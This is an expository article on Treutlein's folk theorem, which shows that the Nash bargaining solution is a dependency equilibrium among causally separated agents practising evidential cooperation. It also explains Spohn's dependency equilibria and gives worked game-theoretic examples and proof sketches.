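# Treutlein's folk theorem: the Nash bargaining solution as a dependency equilibrium in evidential cooperation

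## Cooperation without contact and the choice of a compromise

Treutlein's folk theorem is a result in game theory about agents who cannot communicate with or affect one another, but who treat their own choices as evidence about what the others choose. It shows that any outcome can be an equilibrium among these agents if it leaves each of them at least as well off as if everyone served only their own values. One such outcome is given by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from cooperation.

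Johannes Treutlein proved the theorem in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), within a model of cooperation between causally separated agents who each treat their own choice as evidence about the others' choices. This idea from decision theory is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Caspar Oesterheld introduced it as "multiverse-wide superrationality" in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's word for cooperating because one's partners reason the same way.

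### From identical programs to distant strangers

The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other program does, each program gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. By the usual analysis, both defect and get 1, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

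Now suppose the two programs have the same source code and the same input. They still cannot affect each other, but they will produce the same output, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. A program's expected utility is 2 conditional on cooperating, because its twin cooperates too, and 1 conditional on defecting. An evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates.

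The argument also works for programs that are not exact copies, if they are likely enough to make the same choice. If the other program makes the same choice with probability q, cooperating has a conditional expected utility of 2q, and defecting has one of q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better when q is above 3/4.

Many philosophers reject this reasoning. Causal decision theorists count only what an act brings about, and a program's output brings about nothing in its twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses the same case with two people who think alike, and concludes that cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good news about the other player but does not influence them, and that defecting is better. Treutlein does not try to settle the dispute. Treutlein assumes evidential decision theory but expects the analysis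 to carry over to other theories that account for dependencies between similar agents.

The size of the universe turns this puzzle into ECL. People on Earth probably can't affect most of the universe, and if it is large enough, it contains agents who reason about decisions much as humans do but want different things. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. This agent can remove a bit more of it, a gain of 1 by its own values, or build a happy society full of art and science, a gain of 100 for agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, a lover of art faces the reverse choice. Her world already has most of what could interest her, but it still contains a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve.

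Diminishing returns are what make a trade possible here. Each agent has used up the best local opportunities for its own values and left the best opportunities for the other's values untouched. If both switch, both gain by their own lights, provided that each cares about what happens in the other's part of the universe. Neither can propose the exchange or check on it. But if the two reason alike, the decision to help is evidence that the other helps as well. (In the related idea of acausal trade, agents reach a deal by simulating one another. In ECL, similarity of reasoning takes the place of simulation.)

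Oesterheld deliberately applies the argument to distant agents. People on Earth usually know a good deal about each other already, so their own choices give them little further evidence about what others will do. For example, someone who has just heard from a reliable source that 18 of the 19 other players will defect learns next to nothing about those players from deciding to cooperate.

### Types, and why independent agents serve themselves

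Treutlein models each causally separate universe as a player. A player's type consists of its values and its options for serving its own and others' values. There are n players and finitely many types. Each player knows n and its own type, and derives probabilities for the other players' types from a shared prior. The shared prior and the finite n are both simplifications, and Treutlein grants that a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite.

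Two further assumptions simplify the mathematics. The first, additive separability, is that a player's utility is the sum of separate contributions from each player's action. This suits a total utilitarian, who adds up welfare wherever it occurs, but not someone who cares about average welfare across the whole universe, because the value of one more happy life here then depends on the number and welfare of lives elsewhere. The second, anonymity, is that only types matter, so two universes with the same type are interchangeable.

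An action then amounts to a list of numbers, one for each type, recording how much utility the action gives to a player of that type. A profile, α, assigns an action to every type. The expected utility of a player of type t is

EU_t(α) = α_{t,t} + (n − 1) Σ_{t′} p(t′ | t) α_{t′,t}

The first term, α_{t,t}, is what the player produces for itself in its own universe. Inside the sum, α_{t′,t} is what a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any given other player having type t′. The sum runs over all types, including t, so it is the expected contribution of one other player. The factor n − 1 is the number of other players.

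One of Treutlein's examples has three players and two equally likely types. Each player has one unit of resources, and spending r units on a type's values yields √r in utility for that type. A type 1 player's expected utility is 2α_{1,1} + α_{2,1}, where α_{i,j} is the utility a type i player produces for type j. The coefficients are 2 and 1 because the player knows its own type and each of the other two is equally likely to be either type. If everyone spends everything on their own values, each player's expected utility is 2. If everyone gives a fifth of their resources to the other type's values, it rises to about 2.24, a gain of 12%.

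With a very large number of players, the first term becomes negligible relative to the sum, and an even split of resources is worth 41% more than no compromise. The gain depends heavily on the players' beliefs. When each type thinks that any other player shares its type with probability 3/4, the best symmetric compromise is worth only about 5% more than no compromise. A player who is certain that all the others share its type gains nothing from compromise, because it has nobody to trade with.

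None of these gains appear in the standard equilibrium. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type does best given its beliefs about others' types, taking the others' actions as independent of its own. So when a player of type t compares two actions, the sum over other players is the same for both, and only α_{t,t} differs. The player therefore takes the action that makes α_{t,t} largest, regardless of how it affects anyone else.

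Treutlein proves this for finitely many actions (Proposition 36) and for a continuous range of them (Proposition 49). In the continuous version, all players of a type depart from the profile together, which seems to conflict with the assumption of independence. The answer is the same, though, because the type's own contribution is then α_{t,t} times 1 + (n − 1)p(t | t), which is still largest when α_{t,t} is. The choice is open only when two actions tie for the largest α_{t,t}. The type may then take either, even if one would do far more good for other types.

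### Which compromise?

Agents who want to cooperate still have to know what cooperating involves. Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximize the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. The sum should be the same because players who trade off each other's values at different rates can always gain from a further exchange. Suppose that Alice can produce 3 units of utility for Bob by giving up 1 of her own, while Bob, from his current position, can produce only 1 for Alice by giving up 1. If Alice gives up 1 and Bob gives up 2, each comes out 1 ahead. Treutlein proves the general claim for additively separable games in which each player's options form a set with a smooth boundary.

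It is harder to choose the weights for adding up the players' utility functions. One of Oesterheld's suggestions is to scale every utility function to the same variance before adding them. Treutlein gives a counterexample with two players who have two actions each. If both act in their own interest, both get 0. Their utility functions have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so they receive equal weight, and the sum is largest for an outcome that gives −1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, because the action player 2 prefers is already the better one for player 1. A rational player 1 would therefore refuse the compromise. Treutlein concludes that a compromise should leave everyone better off than they would be without it, and turns to bargaining theory, which includes the outcome without a compromise in its definition of the problem.

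The baseline, called the disagreement point, is the set of payoffs that players are assumed to receive if there is no compromise. Players in ECL do not bargain, so the situation does not determine what "no compromise" means, and the modeller has to choose. The natural choice, which the main result uses, is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type serves its own values.

Given a disagreement point d, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome, among those that leave no player below d, that maximizes the product of the players' gains over d. For two players with payoffs x₁ and x₂, the product is (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂). In the version with types, the product has one factor per type, raised to the power of that type's weight. Treutlein discusses setting each weight equal to the type's prior probability, so that splitting a type into two identical halves doesn't change the solution.

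Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the product for two players from a few conditions. The solution must be Pareto optimal, which means that no feasible alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. It must be symmetric, so that players in interchangeable positions gain equally. It must not depend on the units or zero point used to measure each player's utility. It must also be independent of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options other than the chosen one doesn't change the choice. Treutlein also lists individual rationality, the condition that no player gets less than at the disagreement point.

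Nash's proof starts by setting the disagreement point at zero and rescaling the two utilities so that the outcome with the largest product sits at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because mixing a little of such an outcome with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line where utilities sum to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the only possible solution for that square. Shrinking the square to the actual feasible set removes only irrelevant alternatives, so (1, 1) is the solution there too.

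In Treutlein's running example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can divide their units between Alice's values and Bob's. Alice gets one unit of utility for every unit that either of them spends on her values. Bob's values have diminishing returns: if one person spends r units on them, Bob gets √(2r) units of utility, and the utility from Alice's spending is added to the utility from his own. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. This is wasteful because the last unit Bob spends on himself adds only about 0.33 to his utility, while the first unit from Alice would add about 1.41.

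If the disagreement point is the self-serving outcome, then under the Nash bargaining solution Alice spends about 8.15 units on her own values and Bob spends about 3.15 units on hers. Each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values, because splitting that spending evenly between the two places produces the most utility for him. Both end up better off than at the disagreement point. The table also gives the outcomes in which only one of them keeps to the compromise.

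| Who keeps to the compromise | Alice's spending on her own values | Bob's spending on Alice's values | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Both | 8.15 | 3.15 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Only Bob | 10 | 3.15 | 13.15 | 1.92 |
| Only Alice | 8.15 | 0 | 8.15 | 5.08 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again. If Bob's spending is held fixed, Alice does best to keep all 10 units for herself, and the same is true for Bob if Alice's spending is held fixed. Bargaining theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming a binding agreement, but Alice and Bob can't make one because they are in separate universes.

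The name "folk theorem" comes from the study of repeated games, which offer another way to support cooperation without contracts. According to a folk theorem, players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain almost any mutually acceptable outcome as an equilibrium, because they can punish a departure in later rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a well-known version, which covers every feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them.

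Alice and Bob choose only once, and neither ever finds out what the other did, so neither can punish the other in a later round. In a dependency equilibrium, evidence takes the place of punishment, because players judge each action by what it indicates about the other players' actions. Treutlein's theorem concerns whether a compromise that nobody can enforce can be an equilibrium of this kind.

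## Dependency equilibria and Spohn's original theorem

Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, devised the dependency equilibrium to show that cooperation can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Spohn had the idea in 1982 but dismissed it as nonsense because it seemed to require each player's choice to cause the other's. Spohn later changed position and set the idea out in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) and, more briefly, in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007).

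### Conditioning on one's own action

The definition starts from a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of actions. It represents the players' beliefs and allows their actions to be dependent. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it might give probability 1/2 to joint cooperation and 1/2 to joint defection. Neither player's action is certain, but the two always match.

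Let a be an action of player 1 and b an action of player 2. Under the joint distribution p, the probability of b given a is

p(b | a) = p(a, b) / p(a)

where p(a, b) is the probability of the pair and p(a) is the total probability of a. If u(a, b) is player 1's utility, the conditional expected utility of a is

Σ_b p(b | a) u(a, b)

A dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution in which every action with positive probability has maximal conditional expected utility for the player who takes it. The two programs get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A distribution that puts probability 1/2 on mutual cooperation and 1/2 on mutual defection is not a dependency equilibrium, because defecting has positive probability but a conditional expected utility of 1, compared with 2 for cooperating.

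Cooperation with probability 1 should count as a dependency equilibrium, but the formula is undefined in this case. Defection has probability 0, so the probability of the other player's action given defection is 0 divided by 0. Spohn's official definition avoids this by using a sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, … that approaches p and gives every combination of actions positive probability, so that conditional expected utilities are defined all along the sequence. The distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if, for some such sequence, the conditional expected utility of each action with positive probability under p is at least as high in the limit as that of every alternative. Treutlein requires only that every single action, rather than every combination, has positive probability along the sequence.

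Let p_r give probability 1 − 1/r to joint cooperation and 1/r to joint defection, so that p_r approaches certain cooperation as r grows. At every step, each player can infer from their own choice that the other chooses the same, so defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 2. Certain cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium in Treutlein's version, and a small adjustment to the sequence gives the same result in Spohn's.

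Other sequences can give a different result. If each player independently defects with probability 1/r, a defector can expect the other to cooperate almost certainly, and the value of defecting approaches 3 as r grows. Certain cooperation is still a dependency equilibrium, because one suitable sequence is enough. But p alone does not determine what a departure would indicate about the other player, since that depends on the sequence. The theorist may choose the sequence, and much of what follows depends on this freedom.

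### The prisoner's dilemma

Certain cooperation and certain defection are the two ends of a whole family of dependency equilibria, which Spohn describes with a number x between 0 and 1:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | ½x(1 + x) | ½x(1 − x) |
| Player 1 defects | ½x(1 − x) | ½(1 − x)(2 − x) |

The top row sums to x, so x is the probability that player 1 cooperates, and by symmetry the probability that player 2 does. Dividing each cell by its row's total gives the conditional probabilities. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2, so player 1's expected payoff is 2 × (1 + x)/2, or 1 + x. If player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates with probability x/2, so player 1's expected payoff is 3x/2 + (1 − x/2), which is also 1 + x. Since the two payoffs are equal, both actions may have positive probability. Each player's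 expected payoff rises from 1 at x = 0, where both defect, to 2 at x = 1, where both cooperate.

The two conditional probabilities always differ by 1/2. A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, and gains 2 if the other cooperates rather than defects. A player is therefore indifferent when cooperating raises the probability of the other's cooperation by 1/2. The 3/4 threshold for imperfect copies is the same condition, since 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

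A second family contains unequal outcomes. At one end, joint cooperation, joint defection and defection by player 1 alone each have probability 1/3. Player 1 then expects 2 and player 2 expects 1, the same as player 2 gets from joint defection. Neither player expects more conditional on a different action.

The definition does not depend on symmetry, unlike the "mirror principle", an older argument for cooperation which holds that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Spohn objects that the principle is hard to apply when the players' situations differ, as they do for the agents in ECL.

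### What a player compares when considering a departure

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium already allowed players' actions to be dependent. It is usually described with a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from a known joint distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by taking a different action after hearing theirs.

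The three concepts differ in what a player who considers switching from a to another action a′ believes about the other player:

Nash: Σ_b p(b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(b) u(a′, b)

Correlated: Σ_b p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(b | a) u(a′, b)

Dependency: Σ_b p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(b | a′) u(a′, b)

In a Nash equilibrium, a player's own action carries no information about what the others do, so the player evaluates every action using the same probabilities. In a correlated equilibrium, the recommendation a carries information but the decision to disobey it does not, so the player evaluates a deviation a′ using beliefs conditional on a. The condition for a dependency equilibrium differs only in that the player evaluates a′ using beliefs conditional on a′.

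In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whom the mediator tells to cooperate would gain 1 by defecting, whatever the recommendation reveals about the other player. Joint defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

The three concepts allow different payoffs in the game of Hawk and Dove. Each player can yield or fight. If both yield, each gets 6; if one fights, the fighter gets 7 and the other 2; if both fight, each gets 0. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each yields with probability 2/3 and expects about 4.67. A mediator can raise this to 5.25 by recommending that both yield with probability 1/2, and that only the first player fight or only the second fight with probability 1/4 each. If the mediator recommended that both yield more often, with the rest still split evenly, a player told to yield would do better by fighting. In a dependency equilibrium, both can yield for certain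 and get 6, provided that one player's fighting would be strong enough evidence that the other fights too.

### Bad equilibria

The same mechanism can support outcomes that nobody wants. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. Meeting is worth 2 to the player who hears their favourite and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth 0 to both.

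Suppose that with probability 2/3 both players go to their own favourite concert, and with probability 1/3 both go to the other's favourite. They never meet, so both choices have a conditional expected utility of 0. Since neither choice is better, the distribution is a dependency equilibrium. If the players kept the same individual probabilities but treated their choices as independent, each would have an expected utility of 2/3, so their belief in a dependence leaves both worse off.

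The game also shows why the exact limit condition matters. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, study the concept with algebraic geometry and first consider a stricter condition, under which all of a player's actions must have the same conditional expected utility in the limit, even those with probability 0. Under this condition, both players going to the Bach concert with certainty is not a dependency equilibrium, although it is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets 2 from going to Bach and could never get more than 1 from going to Stravinsky, so no sequence of probability distributions makes the two expected utilities equal in the limit. Spohn's condition requires only that no action have a higher conditional expected utility in the limit than the actions played with positive probability, so Stravinsky can be worse. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a dependency equilibrium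 under Spohn's definition, which Treutlein follows.

### Spohn's theorem

With so many equilibria, good and bad, Spohn asks which of them are Pareto-optimal among the dependency equilibria, and calls these the most interesting or attractive ones. A partial answer is Observation 5 in the 2007 article, which Spohn had already proved in 2003:

*In a two-player game, if a pure outcome is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium, then it is a dependency equilibrium.*

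A pure outcome is one in which each player takes a particular action for certain. Call these actions a* and b*, and let p be the distribution that gives the pair probability 1. In the Nash equilibrium, let player 1 take each action a with probability s(a), and let player 2 independently take each action b with probability t(b). Call the resulting joint distribution q. Spohn mixes the two:

p_r = (1 − 1/r) p + (1/r) q

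As r grows, the weight on the Nash equilibrium goes to zero and p_r approaches p. We assume for now that q gives every action positive probability, so every conditional probability under p_r exists.

Consider an action a of player 1 other than a*. Under p it never occurs, so all of its probability in p_r comes from the Nash component. Therefore

p_r(b | a) = (1/r) s(a) t(b) / ((1/r) s(a)) = t(b)

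The factor 1/r cancels. However small the weight on the Nash equilibrium becomes, a departure remains conclusive evidence that both players are following that equilibrium, so player 2's action has the Nash probabilities t. The conditional expected utility of a is therefore Σ_b t(b) u(a, b). By the definition of a Nash equilibrium, this is at most the equilibrium payoff, and by assumption the proposed outcome is worth at least that payoff.

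If player 1 takes a*, the probability that player 2 takes b* approaches 1, so the conditional expected utility of a* approaches u(a*, b*). In the limit, no other action does better than a*. The same argument applies to player 2, which completes the proof for this case.

In Hawk and Dove, suppose the proposed outcome is mutual yielding and q is the symmetric Nash equilibrium. A player would get 7 by fighting if the other were certain to yield. But under Spohn's mixture, the other yields with probability only 2/3 given that the player fights, so the expected payoff from fighting is 7 × 2/3, or about 4.67, which is less than the 6 from mutual yielding.

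If the Nash equilibrium gives some actions probability 0, the mixture may still leave conditional probabilities undefined. Spohn fixes this by giving those actions a small probability, so that the other player still follows the Nash probabilities when one of those actions is played. Spohn only sketches this step, and Treutlein's proof gives the construction.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and the other wins 1 if they differ. Each player's expected payoff in the Nash equilibrium is 1/2, and no pure outcome gives both players at least that much, so no pure outcome meets the condition. The game still has dependency equilibria besides the Nash equilibrium, including one in which the same player always loses.

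### Does the belief require a causal loop?

Spohn originally dismissed dependency equilibria because each player's choice seems to cause the other's, and this is still the obvious objection to them. When one event makes another more probable, the usual explanation is that the first influences the second. Player 2's choice can depend on player 1's if player 2 sees player 1's move first, but in a dependency equilibrium each player's choice is evidence about the other's.

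Spohn replies that two events can be correlated because they have a common cause, a principle due to Hans Reichenbach. An action results from the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, which Spohn calls the agent's decision situation. Decision situations form over time, and two people can influence each other while forming theirs. Their later actions may then be correlated without either action affecting the other. Spohn calls such decision situations entangled.

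Causal decision theorists reply that a choice is an intervention, which cuts the action off from whatever would otherwise have caused it, so a common cause can no longer link it to anyone else's action. In a later manuscript, also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus answer that a theory of rational choice must treat the choice as a product of the agent's beliefs and desires. They argue that the two suspects in the original prisoner's dilemma story, who had a long career of joint crimes, had many occasions to form entangled beliefs and need not give them up in separate cells.

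In a dialogue at the end of the 2003 paper, an imaginary critic points out that a player is still free to break the entanglement and would be better off defecting. Spohn's spokesman calls this "the hardest question of all". He suggests that players can be jointly committed, so that breaking the commitment would be irrational for each, but then falls back on the weaker claim that one *may* represent the players as entangled and that cooperation is then rational.

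Spohn's argument supports only the weaker claim. A common cause explains how the actions can be correlated without a loop, but not why a player should treat the correlation as a reason to cooperate. A causal decision theorist can believe in the common cause and still defect. Treutlein's model assumes evidential decision theory, so it needs only the correlation.

In ECL, however, the correlation must have a different source, because agents in separate universes have no shared history. Treutlein attributes it to the similarity of their decision procedures and situations, as with the two identical programs. Treutlein suggests that the correlation could be a logical dependence, which needs no common cause, or that the shared procedure could count as an abstract common cause.

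### More players, and where the beliefs come from

In a manuscript submitted to *Theoretical Economics*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus extend the theory to any finite number of players. They also strengthen the theorem by showing that a pure outcome is a dependency equilibrium if every player likes it at least as much as some dependency equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. As in Spohn's original proof, a departure from the outcome indicates that the players are in the less attractive equilibrium.

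Spohn and colleagues also show that no player's expected utility in a dependency equilibrium falls below that player's security level, which is the most the player can guarantee by settling on one action, whatever the others do. This holds because the action that guarantees the security level has at least that value under any beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma the security level is 1, which rules out an equilibrium in which one player cooperates for certain and the other defects. In matching pennies it is 0, which is why one player can always lose in equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues know of no necessary and sufficient condition for a pure outcome.

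The manuscript also considers how players might come to hold suitable beliefs. In one result, all players share the same joint distribution, including what it implies about actions of probability 0, and they know both that they share it and that everyone maximizes conditional expected utility. Their distribution is then a dependency equilibrium. The proof is almost immediate, as it is for the corresponding result about Nash equilibria, and Spohn and colleagues call the theorem trivial. The theorem assumes the shared belief and doesn't explain how it arises. Treutlein considers this assumption too restrictive unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings the players' beliefs together, and adopts it only as a starting point.

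Other results describe players who revise their beliefs step by step, shifting probability towards actions with higher conditional expected utility. For three such rules, Spohn and colleagues prove that beliefs stop changing exactly when they form a dependency equilibrium, but not that the process ever stops. Two of the rules adjust the probabilities of each player's actions separately, which may gradually erase the dependence between different players' actions. The third avoids this by shifting probability towards combinations of actions in which everyone's action is a best response.

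Spohn and colleagues suggest that players could form dependent beliefs by recording how often each combination of actions occurred in past play, rather than how often each opponent took each action. Neighbours or trading partners could learn this way that their choices are correlated. Agents who never observe one another have no such record and would have to infer the dependence from what they know about their own reasoning.

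These results don't determine which of the many equilibria allowed by the theorem players should choose. When the critic in Spohn's dialogue asks what players should do if several dependency equilibria are Pareto-optimal, the reply is that they can use bargaining theory, as in ordinary games. Treutlein does this with the Nash bargaining solution. But the theorem of Spohn and colleagues covers only games with finitely many actions in which players know one another's utilities, whereas players in ECL are uncertain about others' types and can divide their resources in any proportion.

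## Treutlein's generalization and its proof

To extend Spohn's two-player theorem to ECL, Treutlein first proves a version for many players with uncertain types and finitely many actions, then adapts the proof to continuous actions. Continuous actions matter because a bargaining solution can fall anywhere in the range of possible divisions, as when Alice keeps 8.15 of her 10 units. Spohn wrote in 2007 that the extension to more than two players seemed routine, but did not carry it out.

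### Finitely many actions

In the finite model, a joint distribution gives the probabilities of everyone's actions for each possible assignment of types to players. A player's own action, such as cooperating, is evidence about the others' actions but not about their types.

The theorem compares two profiles. In the proposed profile α, each player takes a definite action that depends on their type. In the comparison profile σ, players may randomize, independently of one another. Theorem 38 can be put as follows:

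*If no player of any type can get more, by any action against σ, than α gives that player, then α is a dependency equilibrium.*

In symbols, the condition is

EU_i(α; t_i) ≥ EU_i(σ_{−i}, a_i; t_i)

for every player i, type t_i and action a_i, where σ_{−i} is what everyone except player i does under σ.

The comparison profile σ does not have to be an equilibrium. Spohn used a Nash equilibrium because no player can beat its payoff by deviating unilaterally, but Treutlein requires only that no unilateral deviation from σ beats the payoff from α. If σ is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, this condition holds whenever α gives every type at least its equilibrium payoff. Corollary 39 states this result, which generalizes Spohn's.

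The proof uses Spohn's mixture, which puts weight (r − 1)/r on α and 1/r on σ. A player who takes an action outside α can infer that the others are following σ. The same mixture works for every player at once, however many there are.

If σ gives some actions probability 0, the mixture needs another part. Treutlein keeps weight (r − 1)/r on α but splits the rest, putting (r − 1)/r² on σ and 1/r² on cases in which one player takes an action that σ leaves out and all the others follow σ. A player who follows σ never takes an omitted action, so these cases don't overlap. They become negligible relative to σ as r grows, so in the limit they don't affect what a player infers from an action that σ includes.

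The distributions in the sequence need not be equilibria, since they may give positive probability to actions that don't maximize conditional expected utility. Portakal and Windisch found a different sufficient condition for finite games. It uses linear algebra and guarantees a family of equilibria without zero probabilities around the pure outcome.

With additive separability and anonymity, the test becomes a short calculation. Let β be the profile in which each type serves its own values. By Corollary 40, α is a dependency equilibrium if, for every type t,

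α_{t,t} − β_{t,t} + (n − 1) Σ_{t′} p(t′ | t)(α_{t′,t} − β_{t′,t}) ≥ 0

The difference α_{t,t} − β_{t,t} is what a player loses in its own universe by adopting the compromise. The sum is the expected change in what one other player contributes. It includes a loss for the case where that player has the same type, because that player also no longer serves only the values the two share.

Treutlein illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between players of two equally likely types. A player who cooperates produces 2 units of utility for every player, whatever their type. A player who defects produces 3 for each player of their own type, including themselves, and nothing for the other type. The condition for universal cooperation is

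−1 + (n − 1)(½ × (−1) + ½ × 2) = −1 + (n − 1)/2 ≥ 0

which holds from three players on. The loss of 1 at home is fixed, while every additional player brings an expected gain of 1/2. With two players, universal cooperation gives each an expected utility of 4 and universal defection gives 4.5. With three players both give 6, and with ten players cooperation gives 20 against 16.5. (Treutlein's own figures for ten players, 22 and 18, are correct for ten *other* players.)

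The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Treutlein finds no dependency equilibrium with cooperation for two players, but assumes that players of the same type always act alike. Without that assumption, a player could believe that defecting is evidence that a partner of the other type will defect but one of the same type will still cooperate. Defecting would then yield 3 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 4, the same as cooperating, so cooperation could be an equilibrium, though this belief seems hard to justify.

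### Continuous actions

In the continuous model, each type t chooses a point from a set 𝒜_t. The point's coordinates are the utilities that the choice produces for each type. The set is closed, bounded, and convex (any mixture of two options is also an option). A joint distribution now covers one action per type, so all players of a type act alike.

The finite definition requires every action to have positive probability along the sequence. This is impossible with a continuum of actions, because a distribution can give positive probability to only countably many points. Treutlein therefore conditions on sets of actions instead of single actions. For example, Alice can ask what to expect if she keeps between 9.9 and 10 units, even if keeping exactly 9.95 has probability 0. Along the sequence, every nonempty open set of a type's actions must have positive probability. The profile α is a dependency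 equilibrium if, for some such sequence approaching α, sets containing a type's proposed action α_t have at least as high a conditional expected utility in the limit as any open set of alternatives.

"Approaches" also needs a looser meaning. Treutlein uses weak convergence, which requires the expected value of every continuous function to converge. A sequence of distributions that narrows around α then converges to certainty of α, even if every distribution in the sequence gives α itself probability 0.

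Theorem 51 is the continuous counterpart of Theorem 38:

*A profile α is a dependency equilibrium if there is a comparison profile β such that, for every type t and every action β′_t available to it,*

EU_t(α) ≥ EU_t(β_{−t}, β′_t)

Here β_{−t} is what all types other than t do under β. The proof, in Treutlein's Appendix C, uses the sequence

q_r = ((r − 1)/r) δ_α + ((r − 1)/r²) δ_β + (1/r²) s

The distributions δ_α and δ_β assign probability 1 to α and β, respectively. The distribution s represents departures from β by a single type. It selects one type at random and draws that type's action from all those available to it, while every other type plays β. At r = 100, the weights are 99% on δ_α, 0.99% on δ_β and 0.01% on s.

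What type t expects in the limit depends on which actions the set contains:

| Actions in the set | What the other types do | Expected utility of type t |
|---|---|---|
| α_t, possibly with others | α | EU_t(α) |
| β_t but not α_t | β | EU_t(β) |
| Neither α_t nor β_t | β | An average of EU_t(β_{−t}, β′_t) over actions β′_t in the set |

By the theorem's assumption, no entry in the last column is greater than EU_t(α), which completes the proof.

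The mixture's weight on α makes the sequence converge to α. The lone departures give every open set positive probability, so every conditional expected utility exists. They also ensure that a type that plays neither α_t nor β_t can be certain that the other types are playing β.

Under s, type t plays β_t when it happens to draw an action close to β_t and whenever another type departs. Without the separate weight on β, a type t that played β_t would therefore expect another type to be acting at random, and that random action might benefit t. Because β has r − 1 times the weight of the lone departures, this possibility becomes negligible.

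Alice and Bob fit the model as two types if each is certain that the other player has the other type. Let β be the outcome in which both keep everything, and suppose that a lone departure divides the departing player's units uniformly at random. Without β, the mixture would contain only α and lone departures. If Alice then kept between 9.9 and 10 units, she would expect Bob to be the one departing and to give her 2.5 units on average, for a total of about 12.5, which is more than the 11.31 she gets from the bargain. With β included, she expects about 10.01 at r = 100 and exactly 10 in the limit.

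### The Nash bargaining solution as an equilibrium

The result on bargaining now takes two short steps. Suppose that β is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium and that α gives every type at least as much as β does. Then, for every type t and action β′_t,

EU_t(α) ≥ EU_t(β) ≥ EU_t(β_{−t}, β′_t)

The first inequality holds by the assumption about α, and the second by the definition of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Theorem 51 then implies that α is a dependency equilibrium, which is Corollary 52.

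Proposition 53 applies the corollary to the Nash bargaining solution. If the disagreement point consists of the payoffs from β, the solution gives every type more than β does, so the profile that produces it is a dependency equilibrium.

The bargain gives Alice 11.31 and Bob 3.84. If Alice departs from it, she expects Bob to keep all his units, so she gets at most the 10 she can produce for herself. If Bob departs, he expects nothing from Alice and gets at most √10, about 3.16, so neither gains by departing. Alice would get 13.15 if she kept everything while Bob stuck to the bargain, but under these beliefs her keeping everything is evidence that Bob departs too.

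In this sequence, even a tiny departure by one of them is conclusive evidence that the other gives nothing. If Alice keeps 8.2 units instead of 8.15, her expected utility drops from 11.31 to about 8.2. The definition doesn't require such an abrupt change. The bargain is also a dependency equilibrium if each unit that one of them withholds indicates that the other withholds a unit too, until the other has none left to withhold.

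The proof uses only one property of the Nash bargaining solution, that nobody falls below the disagreement point. It doesn't depend on the solution maximizing a product, or on the types' weights. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes players' gains proportional to the most each could have gained, is therefore also an equilibrium if it leaves no type worse off than β.

Because every type gains strictly, the result also avoids a weakness in the definition. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus note that an action could be worse than an alternative at every step of the sequence and equal it only in the limit, and they suggest that the definition should perhaps exclude such cases. Here, for any given set of departures, the bargain is strictly better from some point in the sequence onwards.

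These results require dependence between the players' actions. Treutlein proves for the finite model (Proposition 41) that if the actions are independent in every distribution of the sequence, then the dependency equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A player's own action is then no evidence about the others, so conditional expected utilities are the same as ordinary ones. In the additively separable model, even evidential decision theorists would then serve only their own values.

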